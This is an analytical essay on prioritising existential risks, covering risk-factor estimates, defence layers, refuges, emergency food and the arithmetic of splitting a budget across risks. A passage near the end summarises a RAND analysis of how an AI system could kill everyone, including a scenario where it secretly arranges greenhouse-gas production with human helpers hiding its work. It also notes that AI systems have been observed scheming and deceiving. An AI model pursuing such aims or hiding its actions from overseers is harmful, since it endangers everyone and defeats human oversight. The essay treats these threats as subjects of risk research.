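Clare left the first pathway, international tension, out of his calculation because he was too uncertain about it, even about whether tension does more harm than good. He thought it could do harm in two main ways. Hostile governments find it harder to cooperate on pandemics, climate change and new technology, and they rush to develop dangerous weapons, which could then go off by accident. His main example is the Cold War. The United States invented nuclear weapons during the Second World War, but the superpowers built up their missiles and nuclear submarines later, when they feared each other but were not fighting.

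However, governments also invest in defences when tensions are high, and these could help against accidents as well as attacks. A divided world may also be less likely to make the same mistake everywhere. Clare suggests that Covid could have been even worse if every country had adopted a policy like the United States'.

Leaving tension out of a model for this reason is understandable, but it removes the pathway that matters most for cross-cutting work. If nearly all the risk from war comes from new weapons, a funder could try to reduce it directly, for example through a ban on one class of weapon. Tension affects the risks from AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons at once, so a funder would need broader diplomacy to address it. If tension is harmful on balance, a model that omits it will understate the value of that diplomacy, even if its other numbers are accurate.

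It also complicates the comparison with Ord. Clare says his 1% to 2% "lines up nicely" with Ord's tenth of a one-in-six risk. But Ord chose his figure because he thought a world without the prospect of great-power war would have more international cooperation and build fewer weapons. The effect on cooperation belongs to the pathway Clare left out. They reached similar numbers partly by counting different things, so their agreement is only weak evidence for either. If both were right about the parts they had in mind, the true contribution would be larger than either figure. The effects Ord describes also depend on governments knowing that war has become less likely, since they won't disarm or cooperate in response to a change they haven't noticed.

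Several academics whom Clare consulted "kind of hated" the model. They objected that it had no feedback loops, such as new weapons raising tensions that then lead to more weapons. It also left out rogue states and regional quarrels that draw in larger powers, as in the Balkans before the First World War. In a comment on the post, Stefan Schubert added that if most of the risk comes from future weapons, the countries to worry about are those most likely to build them. These might include Britain, France or Israel, and the size of Russia's present nuclear arsenal would matter less. This criticism is useful to a funder because it affects which officials a dialogue should bring together.

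Clare posted the model on 3 February 2022, three weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine.

### Climate change as a factor

In his table, Ord puts the chance that climate change directly causes an existential catastrophe at 1 in 1,000. In the interview he guesses that its contribution as a risk factor is between 0.1% and 1%, so probably larger than the direct risk but not ten times as large. He imagines a century in which climate change is no longer a problem, so that international tensions are lower, governments can direct their willingness to cooperate towards other issues, and the people who now fight climate change can work on other dangers.

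The last of these benefits is odd for a funder. If climate change is harmful partly because it takes up so much effort, spending more effort on it increases that harm, at least until the problem is largely solved.

The size of the contribution depends mostly on which other risks climate change makes worse. Ord is sceptical of the common focus on double catastrophes, such as extreme warming followed by a pandemic, because the chance that two unlikely events both happen is usually very small. In his example, extreme climate change has a 1 in 20 chance of happening and would multiply another risk by ten. If that other risk is an existential catastrophe from a natural pandemic, which he puts at 1 in 10,000, the increase is 0.05 × 9 × 0.01%, or 0.0045 percentage points. To add half a percentage point, extreme warming would have to make such a catastrophe about a thousand times more likely.

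A mild effect on a large risk matters far more. Ord suggests that the strain ordinary warming puts on governments might raise the risks from AI and engineered pandemics by about a tenth. His estimates for those two risks total 13.3%. Without the strain they would total 12.1%, so climate change would contribute 1.2 percentage points. That is nearly 270 times the effect through natural pandemics, and slightly above the top of his own range. This was only a rough illustration, and no study has measured whether warming has any such effect on AI safety or biosecurity.

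Ord says that researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk consider climate change a much bigger existential risk than he does, largely because of its indirect effects. Beard and colleagues argued in 2021 that the worst outcomes would probably come through conflict, famine and mass displacement rather than from the heat itself. This is plausible, and it is a reason not to dismiss climate change just because people could still live in Tibet after ten degrees of warming. But if much of the harm comes through conflict, the risk from climate change overlaps with the risk from great-power war. Better diplomacy or slower warming would then reduce both risks, so one can't add the two estimates together.

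### From hazards to systems

Some researchers think it is a mistake to start with a list of hazards and then add risk factors to it. *Democratising Risk* criticises much existential risk research for "simplistic, threat-based models of risk assessment" and says these models take the field away from best practice in disaster risk reduction and climate science. Earthquake researchers, for example, have long known that the death toll depends on the buildings as well as the earthquake.

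Liu, Lauta and Maas applied this way of thinking to existential risk in 2018, dividing risk into hazard, vulnerability and exposure. Exposure is who and what a hazard can reach, which for a large asteroid includes everyone.

A more recent version of the systemic account keeps hazard and vulnerability and adds amplification and latent risk. It starts from what its proponents call the global system, meaning the trade, politics, culture and technology that connect human societies. This system is complex in the technical sense that its parts adapt to one another, so a small disturbance can have a large effect and a large one may have almost none. A jet engine, by contrast, is merely complicated, because an engineer who understands the parts can predict what the engine will do.

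Most of the hazards that worry researchers come from inside this system. Seventy-eight companies and state producers account for more than 70% of cumulative carbon dioxide emissions, nine states have nuclear weapons, and a handful of companies lead in AI. All of them have profit or security incentives to keep creating hazards. A systemic analysis covers these incentives as well as the technical fixes that might come out of a purely hazard-based analysis, such as a safer reactor or a better alignment method.

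Amplification occurs when a hazard causes much more damage than its direct impact. In March 2021 the container ship *Ever Given* ran aground and blocked the Suez Canal, which cost billions of dollars in lost trade. People's responses can also amplify a shock. When food prices rise, governments often restrict exports to protect their own citizens, which usually pushes prices up further. AI might likewise destabilise societies and economies gradually, long before any single system could take control.

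Vulnerability determines how far amplification can go. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam illustrate this with a hundred ladders leaning against a wall. Tying them all together makes each ladder much less likely to fall, but if one falls they all do. As a made-up example, suppose each separate ladder has a 5% chance of falling, independently of the rest. On average five will fall, and the chance that all hundred fall is less than 1 in 10¹³⁰. If the tied ladders have a 0.5% chance of falling, the average number of fallen ladders drops to 0.5, but the chance of losing all hundred rises to 1 in 200.

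Connecting systems can reduce ordinary losses but make it more likely that all of them fail together. Global trade, for example, lets a country with a bad harvest buy grain from elsewhere, which prevents many local famines. But the world increasingly relies on a few staple crops from a few exporting countries, so the failure of one crop or supplier could affect nearly everyone. The number of air passengers rose from two billion to four billion a year between 2000 and 2019, which helps people trade and travel but also helps a new virus spread.

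Latent risk is created now but stays dormant until conditions change. For example, some scientists propose cooling the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. This might work well for decades, but if a war stopped the spraying, the planet would warm very quickly. The loss of easily reached coal and oil is another example. Earlier generations industrialised with these fuels and used most of them up. This does no harm today, but it might prevent the survivors of a collapse from industrialising again.

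Researchers on "polycrisis" study similar connections. Lawrence and colleagues define a polycrisis as crises that become causally entangled and together make humanity's prospects much worse. They distinguish slow stresses, which weaken a system, from the triggers that push it into crisis. For example, rising debt and failing harvests might be the stresses, and a sudden jump in fuel prices the trigger. This framework is better than a list of hazards for describing how one crisis leads to another.

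But research on polycrisis and related ideas has mostly concerned disasters smaller than a global catastrophe. It has concentrated on climate change, with much less work on nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens or advanced AI. Polycrisis researchers also tend to trace chains of harm instead of estimating the probability of the worst outcome. That is reasonable for a finance ministry facing several problems at once, but less helpful to a funder who wants to know whether a food crisis has a one in a hundred or a one in a million chance of leading to permanent collapse.

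### Can anyone estimate the effect of a systemic measure?

On the systemic account, governments could reduce risk in many ways, such as keeping backups of critical infrastructure, dividing networks into parts that can work separately, encouraging a wider variety of crops and setting up central offices responsible for global risks. Its proponents also look for leverage points, where a small change has a large effect. One suggested leverage point is access to computing power, since developers need a great deal of it to train advanced AI.

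Estimating how far any of these measures would lower existential risk is much harder. If nobody can know the full state of the global system, the effects of a new central risk office are also unpredictable. The office would become part of the system and might make things worse, perhaps by leading every country to adopt the same mistaken plan. There is no systematic survey of leverage points across the main hazards. A funder who accepted the whole account might still not know whether to give the next million dollars to seed banks or spare power transformers.

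A defender of cross-cutting measures can reply that estimates for direct measures are less reliable than they look. An analyst who calculates how many people a nuclear war would kill while assuming that trade and government carry on as before will get a precise answer that may be far too low. If the world is as interconnected as the ladders, leaving out the connections biases the comparison against measures that strengthen the whole system. Clare's omission of international tension is an example of this bias.

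The reply is stronger when researchers can measure an intermediate result. For example, they can estimate how many people a country could feed if sunlight fell by a given amount, and how many more it could feed with larger grain stores or different crops. They can do this without knowing whether a volcano or a nuclear war caused the darkness. To turn the result into a reduction in existential risk, they must still guess how likely such an event is and how much a famine adds to the chance of permanent collapse. Those guesses are very uncertain, but no more so than Clare's ranges for unknown weapons. For a measure such as "make the world less interconnected", researchers haven't agreed on an intermediate result to measure, and the measure could raise or lower the risk. The Covid pandemic spread through global travel and, as Ord pointed out in 2024, exposed the weakness of global institutions,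 but it also spurred innovation in vaccines.

Ord worried from the start that people who learned about risk factors might drift into generic work on schools or prosperity, which many others already support, and neglect particular risks that hardly anyone is working on. In the interview he calls his idea a "dangerous observation" for this reason. The danger is greater with the systemic account, since almost anything can count as part of the global system. Grain stores and spare transformers are safer choices, because people can at least check whether they exist and how long they would last.

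## Prevention, response and resilience

A grain store can feed people when a volcanic eruption or nuclear war makes harvests fail, though it cannot prevent either event. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues sort defences against human extinction into three layers, according to the stage at which they help. Prevention makes a catastrophe less likely to happen. Response makes a catastrophe that has begun less likely to grow into a threat to civilisation worldwide. Resilience makes a global catastrophe less likely to end in extinction, either because it kills everyone or because the survivors never recover. The framework leaves out existential catastrophes that humanity survives, such as a permanent world dictatorship.

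### The formula

A risk causes extinction only if it gets past every layer. Its probability of doing so by some date, such as 2100, is therefore a product:

p = c × g × e

Here c is the probability that the risk gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, g is the probability that such a catastrophe becomes global, and e is the probability that a global catastrophe leads to extinction. In an invented example, a kind of pandemic has c = 0.2, g = 0.5 and e = 0.01. Then p = 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000.

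The most worrying risks are those for which none of the three terms is tiny. Seasonal influenza gets past prevention every year, but the chance that it kills everyone is almost zero.

Because the terms multiply, halving any one of them halves p. But an equal absolute cut, such as half a percentage point, has very different effects on p depending on which term is cut.

| Change | New value of p | Fall in p |
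|---|---|---|
| c from 20% to 19.5% | 0.000975 | 2.5% |
| g from 50% to 49.5% | 0.00099 | 1% |
| e from 1% to 0.5% | 0.0005 | 50% |

Cutting one term lowers p by the size of the cut multiplied by the other two terms. The product of those two terms is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 for e, 0.005 for c and 0.002 for g. A given cut in e therefore lowers p 20 times as much as the same cut in c, and 50 times as much as the same cut in g.

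This doesn't make resilience the best use of money, since lowering e by half a percentage point means eliminating half of the ways in which a global pandemic could still wipe out humanity. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend asking which term one can halve the most times with the available money. A term close to 100% is usually a poor candidate. If a large asteroid hits the Earth, for example, the damage is global almost at once, so g is close to 100% and there is little anyone could do to lower it. The money should go to deflection and food supplies. NASA has tested deflection with its DART spacecraft, which struck a small asteroid and changed its orbital period by 33 minutes. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) adds that whether the method works depends on how early astronomers find the object and what it is like.

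### When to defend every layer

Halving a term usually becomes more expensive each time, as the cheap opportunities run out. Suppose the first halving costs $1 million for e, $4 million for c and $16 million for g, and each further halving of the same term costs twice as much as the one before.

A funder with $3 million should then spend it all on resilience, which buys two halvings. A funder with $27 million should spend $15 million on resilience and $12 million on prevention, which buys six halvings and reduces p to 1/64 of its original value. Response becomes worth funding only after that, when the next halving costs $16 million in every layer. With $75 million, the funder can buy one more halving in each layer, reducing p to 1/512. Spending $75 million on resilience alone would buy only six halvings.

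Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend spreading money across the prevention, response and resilience layers only when the budget is fairly large. The relevant budget is the total from all funders, so a small foundation may do best to put all its money into whichever layer others have neglected.

A further reason for governments to favour prevention is that they also care about pandemics that could never cause extinction. Preventing a pandemic avoids all the deaths it would have caused, whereas a refuge becomes useful only after a great many people have died.

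### Interactions

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that they ignore interactions between layers. In their example, travel restrictions during a pandemic strengthen response but might weaken resilience by slowing research on a treatment that would have made the disease survivable.

The halving rule can also fail when a measure works only on pandemics that could never cause extinction. Suppose half of the pandemics in the example above come from ordinary pathogens that could never cause extinction, and half from engineered ones with e = 2%. A new vaccine programme stops every ordinary outbreak from becoming global but has no effect on the engineered ones. g falls from 50% to 25%, but p is still 1 in 1,000, because every pandemic that now becomes global is an engineered one and e has doubled. A funder should therefore check that a halving applies to the cases that could end in extinction.

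Risks can also interact. In the deadliest accident in aviation history, two aircraft collided on a runway crowded with traffic that controllers had diverted after a terrorist attack at another airport. Similarly, two global catastrophes in quick succession might cause extinction when neither would have alone. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also leave open how to divide money between risks, though they note that one could write a separate product for each risk.

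### How risks get past the layers

The origin of a risk determines how prevention can fail. Natural risks start without human involvement. A risk that a few people could trigger is unseen if they don't know of the danger, an accident if they know of it but don't intend harm, and malicious if they do. Other risks require the actions of many people. These are latent if nobody has noticed the harm, as with burning fossil fuels before anyone understood the effect on the climate. They are commons risks if people know of the harm but fail to coordinate, and conflict risks if people cause it deliberately, as in war.

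How to respond to a catastrophe depends on how the damage grows. A large risk is global from the start. A leverage risk becomes global in one or a few big steps, for example when a handful of officials launch a nuclear war. A cascading risk, such as an epidemic, grows in many moderate steps.

In the endgame, a risk must reach the last survivors to cause extinction directly. A ubiquity risk is present everywhere people could live, like a deadly toxin throughout the atmosphere, while a vector risk travels with people, like a virus. In an agency risk, somebody deliberately tries to reach everyone. Extinction can also come indirectly, because the environment no longer supports human life (a habitat risk) or because society has lost an ability it needs in the long run (a capability risk).

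Cotton-Barratt and colleagues apply the scheme to five examples.

| Risk | Origin | Scaling | Endgame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorists release an engineered pandemic | Malicious | Cascading | Vector |
| An asteroid strike causes an impact winter | Natural | Large | Habitat |
| A false alarm triggers a nuclear war, followed by nuclear winter | Accident | Leverage | Habitat |
| A conventional proxy war escalates to nuclear war and irreversible collapse | Conflict | Leverage | Capability |
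| Unforeseen rapid learning produces an AI agent that kills humans so that they cannot interfere with its objectives | Unseen | Leverage | Agency |

Risks in the same category may respond to the same measure. An asteroid strike and a nuclear war started by a false alarm have different causes, but both are habitat risks, so food produced without sunlight would help with either. For cascading risks, early detection and a permanent response team help whatever the cause. If an outbreak doubles every three days, a team that acts nine days sooner faces an eighth as many cases.

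Prevention and response can also address whole classes of risk, but resilience is the clearest example because hazards with very different origins can threaten survivors in the same way.

### Refuges

In *Existential Risks*, Jebari (2014) proposes refuges mainly as protection against dangers that nobody has foreseen. Engineers cannot list every way a nuclear power station might fail, so they add independent safety barriers, each of which should be enough by itself, and Jebari wants a similar barrier for humanity. He describes an underground settlement far from any city, with about 150 people of fertile age, indoor farms, a small nuclear reactor and provisions for at least a few decades. People would have to live there all the time, because anyone who fled there at the last minute could bring in a virus with a long incubation period. States could draft the residents as some countries draft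 jurors, and replace them every year or so. Jebari also suggests a temporary lock, triggered by a crash in global share prices, to stop residents from opening the door too soon.

He bases his rough cost estimate on a $2 billion submarine with a crew of 155. Even at ten times that price, a refuge would cost far less than the $700 billion, before running costs, that he estimates for a Moon colony of 80 people. Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015), in *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, also think refuges could enable survivors to rebuild, if the refuges are isolated and self-sufficient.

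In *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, Beckstead (2015) doubts that refuges would add much. A refuge changes the outcome only if a global catastrophe happens, the people inside survive it, and they can then help civilisation recover when nobody outside could. Many people already live or work in places that partly serve this purpose. Nuclear submarines can stay underwater for more than 90 days, and over 100 largely uncontacted peoples live without modern technology. According to BBC Science Focus, Switzerland has 360,000 underground shelters with room for more than 9 million people, though Beckstead reports that the shelters hold only four and a half months of food.

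Beckstead also reviewed a long list of proposed catastrophes. In some, such as an alien invasion, the people in a refuge would probably die too. Others, such as earthquakes, would do too little damage for anyone to need a refuge, and refuges would help little against very long-term environmental damage, such as climate change. He thought refuges were more promising for food crises and social collapse, where one might keep together a coordinated group with food, tools and the right skills. To put his doubt in terms of the formula, if a refuge would save humanity in a tenth of the cases that would otherwise end in extinction, it would reduce e, and therefore p, by 10%, which is much less than half.

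Jebari's case for refuges rests on unforeseen hazards. Beckstead replies that refuges would probably fail against these for the same reasons they fail against known ones. Mirror bacteria, a hazard missing from Beckstead's list, make this reply less convincing. These hypothetical organisms would be built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life, so immune systems might not recognise them. *The Four Pillars*, a proposal for countering catastrophic biological risks, describes a worst case in which one such organism infects people, animals and plants, persists in soil or dust and spreads around the world within several months. It could kill even uncontacted peoples, but people behind good enough air filters might survive.

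*Last Line of Defense* proposes minimal shelters for this purpose, with filters in series that would cut the number of particles by a factor of 100 trillion. The residents would still need uncontaminated food as long as the bacteria persisted outside. Even the proposal's lead author thinks most effort should go into preventing the catastrophe, at least at this early stage.

### Food without sunlight

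Beckstead would rather fund other work than refuges, including tests of how quickly the world could expand food production in a crisis. In *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture*, Richards (2025) examined an extreme case in which every crop in the world dies at once and none can grow outdoors again. He asked whether the United States could feed itself before its stores ran out.

If the disaster came in September, just before the main harvest, stored crops would last about 21 months, assuming people ate 2,100 kilocalories a day, wasted little and stopped turning grain into animal feed and fuel. If it came in December, they would last almost 70 months. Timing also matters for nuclear winter. According to *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026), soot would greatly reduce crop production for the first several years after a war,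 so a country attacked in September could run out of food well before its harvests recovered.

Some replacements are impractical. Growing enough crops under electric light would take almost seven times as much electricity as the United States generates. Per calorie, growing mushrooms takes 15 to 25 times as much wood as making sugar from wood. Richards found that the most promising food was edible bacteria fed on natural gas. Companies already produce these bacteria for livestock. Feeding the whole country this way would take about 16% of its annual gas production and 6% of its electricity. Engineers could probably build the factories in time, but Richards sees "little room for error" if the disaster comes without warning in September. He therefore recommends designing and piloting the factories in advance. The bacteria don't provide complete nutrition, so people would need supplements or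 other foods.

His calculation assumes that industry is undamaged and that nobody has died except through hunger. Those assumptions are reasonable for a crop disease or a distant eruption, but not for a country whose refineries and power stations have just been bombed. The calculation shows that physical limits need not doom a well-organised industrial country. It does not address whether a country would stay well organised, and poorer countries with smaller stores would have less time.

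Simpler ways of producing food need less industry. *Resilience to abrupt global catastrophic risks disrupting trade* estimates how a city of median size could feed itself from gardens and nearby farms. In a normal climate, 292 square metres of urban land planted with peas could meet one person's energy and protein needs. In a nuclear winter, the best choice would be sugar beet and some spinach, which would need 344 square metres per person, assuming typical yields for these frost-resistant crops.

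### Recovery and trade-offs

If civilisation collapses, its chance of recovery depends partly on what earlier generations have saved. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) models civilisations that collapse and recover, and treats recovery as something that people can make fuller and quicker by preparing in advance. Its example is the Svalbard Global Seed Vault in the Arctic, which holds over one million seed samples. But survivors may not know that a store exists or be able to reach it, and if it contains technical knowledge, they may take a long time to understand it.

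The value of such work depends on how likely a collapse is to be permanent, which nobody knows. If recovery is nearly certain anyway, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would prioritize risks that can get past the resilience layer by other means.

Resilience to one hazard can reduce resilience to another. In *No Place to Hide?*, Jehn, Rössler and colleagues (2026) reviewed 152 documents on nuclear war, volcanic eruptions, asteroids, pandemics and the loss of electricity and other infrastructure, and found no place resilient to all these hazards. Islands can close their borders, and during the Covid pandemic they had about 65 excess deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 194 elsewhere. But they are far from help after a worldwide power failure. A large industrial base makes it easier to produce food without sunlight, but usually depends on digital systems that a cyberattack could disable. Australia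 did best overall, but it relies on imported fuel and medicine.

Good government, food reserves and decentralised infrastructure involve fewer conflicts of this kind, so Jehn and colleagues recommend them first. The evidence for these factors varies in quality because a single mention in the literature was enough to include a factor. Much of the best data comes from Covid, which never came close to threatening extinction, so it is better evidence about g than about e.

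### Adversaries

Resilience protects people much less from agency risks, since an adversary can look for survivors. Beckstead lists runaway AI among the catastrophes that people in refuges would not survive. *Fønix*, a project to build shelters against biological weapons, aims especially to protect people from "non-agentic" disasters.

Still, survivors scattered across the world would make extinction harder even for an AI system. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer (2025) describes how he and two colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, looked for ways an AI system could kill everyone. They concluded that launching all the world's nuclear warheads, of which there are more than 12,000, would probably leave survivors. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species.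 A combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone, but the AI system would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. The AI system could also secretly arrange the manufacture of a few hundred megatons of very powerful greenhouse gases, which would leave nowhere on Earth habitable and make ordinary refuges useless in the long run.

Vermeer thinks an AI system would need four things to cause human extinction: the aim of doing so, control of the necessary physical systems, human helpers who hide what it is doing, and the ability to keep operating after society collapses. Refuges and remote communities matter most if it lacks that last ability, because it might then stop working before it had found everyone.

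The benefit is probably small. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 80% of global AI catastrophes involve a system that can operate without people and has a 95% chance of killing everyone. The other 20% involve a system that depends on people and has a 10% chance of killing everyone. Then e is 78%. Refuges that removed all the extinction risk from the dependent systems would lower e only to 76%, and p by less than 3%. In some of the cases where refuges prevented extinction, the AI system would still control the world outside, which would itself be an existential catastrophe.

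Most work against this risk therefore has to happen earlier, through prevention or a very fast response. In 2020, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classed the danger as unseen because they knew of no machine learning algorithm that could behave this way. Developers have since observed AI systems that can scheme and deceive, so "accident" is now a better label. For accidents, the framework recommends fail-safe designs, strict operating routines and, in some cases, abandoning a technology for a safer one.

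## The arithmetic of reducing several risks

The product c × g × e gives the probability of extinction from one kind of risk. To avoid existential catastrophe altogether, humanity has to survive every risk, so the survival chances also multiply. If the risks are independent and have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, total risk is

R = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

Suppose there are only two risks, independent of each other, one of 10% and one of 90%. The chance of surviving both is 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%, so total risk is 91%. Removing the 10% risk lowers the total to 90%, a fall of one percentage point. Removing the 90% risk lowers it to 10%, a fall of 81 points. The larger risk is nine times as likely, but removing it reduces total risk by 81 times as much.

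Removing a risk helps only if no other risk causes a catastrophe. If there are two independent risks, one of 10% and one of 90%, removing the 10% risk spares one future in ten from it, but the other risk then destroys nine tenths of those futures. Removing the 90% risk spares nine times as many futures, and nine tenths of them survive the remaining risk.

### The break-even rule

Let S be the chance of surviving every risk, and let pⱼ be the probability of catastrophe from risk j. Removing risk j raises S by S × pⱼ/(1 − pⱼ), where pⱼ/(1 − pⱼ) is the odds of that catastrophe. A 10% risk has odds of 1/9 and a 90% risk has odds of 9, so removing the 90% risk raises S 81 times as much as removing the 10% risk. For small risks, the odds are almost the same as the probability.

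A direct measure usually removes only part of a risk. If it cuts risk j by a fraction d, so that a 10% risk cut by a fifth becomes 8%, then S rises by

S × d × (odds of risk j).

A cross-cutting measure that cuts every risk by a fraction r multiplies S by (1 + r × odds) once for each risk. When r is small, the products of several small terms hardly matter, and S rises by about

S × r × (sum of all the odds).

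The cross-cutting measure is therefore better when

r/d > (odds of risk j)/(sum of all the odds).

A cross-cutting measure is better than a direct one if its percentage cut, divided by the direct measure's percentage cut, exceeds the targeted risk's share of the total odds.

Ord's 2020 figures give odds of 0.111 for AI, 0.034 each for engineered pandemics and unforeseen risks, 0.020 for other human-made risks and 0.003 for everything else combined. These add up to 0.204, and AI accounts for about 55% of the total. Cutting every risk by 5% therefore does as much good as cutting AI risk alone by about 9%, from 10% to 9.1%. Either would raise humanity's chance of survival by about 0.8 percentage points.

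The comparison is very different for small risks. A 5% cut in every risk does as much good as a 30% cut in the risk from engineered pandemics, and ten times as much as eliminating the nuclear war risk listed in the table. But that entry covers only catastrophes that a nuclear war would cause directly. By Ord's guess in the 80,000 Hours interview, eliminating great-power war would remove 1.7 percentage points of risk, as much as an 18% cut in AI risk would.

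The rule is also accurate enough for fairly large cuts. It implies that halving every risk would match a 92% cut in AI risk, while the exact figure is 95%. Estimating r and d is harder, because they must be the reductions that the same amount of money would buy, and the published cost estimates are very uncertain.

### Other estimates

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risk in 2022. The median domain expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction from any cause. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on shorter-range questions, gave median estimates of about 0.4% and 1%. Unlike Ord's estimates, these exclude collapse and dystopia. The table compares them with Ord's figures and with versions of those figures in which only the AI entry changes.

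| Estimates | AI's share of the odds | Cut in AI risk that matches a 5% cut in everything |
|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | 0.55 | 9% |
| Ord, but with AI at 1 in 30 | 0.27 | 18% |
| Ord, but with AI at 3 in 10 | 0.82 | 6% |
| Tournament, domain experts | 0.49 | 10% |
| Tournament, superforecasters | 0.40 | 13% |

Ord's estimate for AI is 25 times the superforecasters', but the break-even cut is 9% with his figures and only 13% with theirs. People who disagree greatly about how dangerous the world is can still agree about this choice, because the break-even cut depends on AI's share of the total risk, not on how large that total is. Doubling every entry in Ord's table, which is roughly what he expects if humanity carries on as usual, leaves the break-even cut at about 9%.

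The size of the risk does determine how much either measure is worth. Cutting every risk by 5% raises the chance of survival by 0.8 percentage points on Ord's figures but only 0.05 on the superforecasters'. Someone who accepts the lower estimates might reasonably prefer to spend the money on something other than existential risk.

### Dividing a budget

Funders often compare measures by percentage points of risk removed per dollar. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) shows how this can mislead. Suppose humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one risk and a 40% chance of surviving another. Raising the 4% to 9% increases the total survival chance more than raising the 40% to 80% does, because the first gives 0.09 × 0.4 = 3.6% and the second gives 0.04 × 0.8 = 3.2%.

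The best way to divide a budget depends on the ratio of the chance of surviving each risk to its "addressability", meaning how much a given sum would raise that chance. Money should go first to the risk with the lowest ratio. That ratio rises as the chance of survival improves, and once it equals the next lowest, the funder should start spending on both risks.

Suppose humanity has a 60% chance of surviving one risk and a 70% chance of surviving another, and that spending $100 million on either risk would raise the chance of surviving it by 20 percentage points. A funder with $100 million should spend the first $50 million on the more dangerous risk, which raises that survival chance to 70%, and then split the rest equally. Both survival chances end at 75%, which gives a 56.25% chance of surviving both risks. Splitting the money evenly from the start gives 0.7 × 0.8 = 56%, as does spending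 it all on the more dangerous risk. Both alternatives are only a quarter of a percentage point worse.

Elga and colleagues also asked 783 Americans to divide an imaginary $100 million among three independent disasters. On average, people spread the money more evenly than they should have. They responded fairly well to differences in addressability, but gave too little to the disasters that humanity was least likely to survive. In a second experiment with new participants, one group also saw the factor by which full funding would multiply each survival chance, but this did not improve their allocations. Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision-makers complete budgets, each labelled with its estimated reduction in total risk.

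This is sensible advice, but the problem is much smaller at the levels of risk that most researchers believe in. One of the experiment's examples gave the three disasters probabilities of 98%, 91% and 57%, which leaves less than a 0.1% chance of surviving them all. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that if every risk is below about 10%, adding up the reductions gives nearly the right answer. Elga agreed that the difference is then modest. He calculated that a small improvement in a 90% survival chance is worth 10% more than an equal improvement in a 99% one, and noted that Ord discusses the same effect in an appendix to *The Precipice*.

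Using Ord's figures, removing one percentage point of risk from AI is worth about 7% more than removing one point of risk from engineered pandemics. Estimates of what a million dollars can achieve in either field are far less precise than that, so a funder can usually ignore the difference.

### Uneven cuts

Few real measures cut every risk by the same fraction. The general rule is to multiply each risk's probability by the fraction by which the measure cuts it, then add up the results. Two measures can then be compared by their totals.

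Suppose a diplomacy programme cuts every risk in Ord's table by 5% except AI risk, which it does not affect. The programme is then only as good as a 4.2% cut in AI risk, less than half the earlier figure. Whether a cross-cutting measure reduces the largest risk can therefore matter more than how many risks it reduces.

Unforeseen risks are a reason to favour cross-cutting measures, because direct measures cannot target them. If direct work eliminated every other risk in Ord's table, an unforeseen risk of 1 in 30 would remain. But a measure that works against many known hazards won't necessarily work against unknown ones. Food reserves would help if an unforeseen hazard destroyed harvests, but not if it poisoned the air. A measure that cuts every risk by 5% except the unforeseen ones reduces total risk as much as a 7.6% cut in AI risk would, compared with 9% if it also cut the unforeseen ones.

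A measure can also lower some risks while raising another. Faster economic growth might pay for better hospitals and cleaner energy but also speed up the development of dangerous technology. Suppose growth halved Ord's risks from nuclear war, climate change and natural pandemics, but raised the risk from AI from 10% to 10.1%. It would do slightly more harm than good. A funder who supports a broad measure because it helps with many problems should therefore check its effect on AI risk first, even if that effect looks slight.

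The rule is also limited because it treats a reduction in risk that lasts a year the same as one that lasts a century, and because it assumes that the risks are independent.

### Correlated risks

The risks are probably not independent, because a century of bad governance or a great-power war could make several catastrophes more likely at once. When the same futures are vulnerable to several hazards, protecting them from one achieves less than it would if the risks were independent.

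In an extreme case with only Ord's risks from AI and engineered pandemics, every future in which a pandemic would cause an existential catastrophe would also be one in which AI would. Total risk would then be 10%, not 13%. Eliminating the pandemic risk would not reduce the total, because AI would still cause a catastrophe in those futures. Eliminating the AI risk would reduce the total to 3.3%.

If a cross-cutting measure makes 5% of the endangered futures safe from both hazards, total risk falls by half a percentage point. A direct measure would have to cut AI risk by 7.5% to achieve the same reduction, because a third of the futures it saved from AI would still be lost to a pandemic. If the two risks were independent, a 6.6% cut would be enough.

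Correlation of this kind therefore strengthens the case for cross-cutting work over work on the largest risk, but only moderately. It weakens the case for direct work on a small risk much more.

### When the projects are very large

So far only the probability of survival has mattered, but governments also have to consider what people give up to pay for protection. Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that this makes it impossible to judge large projects one at a time. The catastrophes they consider reduce consumption, the total of what people use and enjoy, but do not end civilisation.

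In Martin and Pindyck's simplest example, two catastrophes will certainly happen at a future date unless society averts them, and each would halve consumption. Consumption is 1 today and would be 0.25 at the future date if both happened. Averting a catastrophe costs 35% of consumption at both dates. They measure welfare at each date as −1 divided by consumption, so a given loss hurts poor people more than rich ones, and values closer to zero are better.

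| Choice | Consumption now | Consumption later | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avert neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5 |
| Avert one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Avert both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −4.73 |

Considered separately, each project passes a cost-benefit test. Society would give up to 40% of its consumption to avert either catastrophe while the other remained a threat, and doing so would cost only 35%. But society should avert only one, because after paying for that, it would give up at most 33% of its remaining consumption to avert the other, which is less than the cost.

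There are two reasons for this. People who have already given up 35% of their consumption feel a further sacrifice more. Averting one catastrophe also makes the future richer, so the remaining catastrophe would do less harm to welfare.

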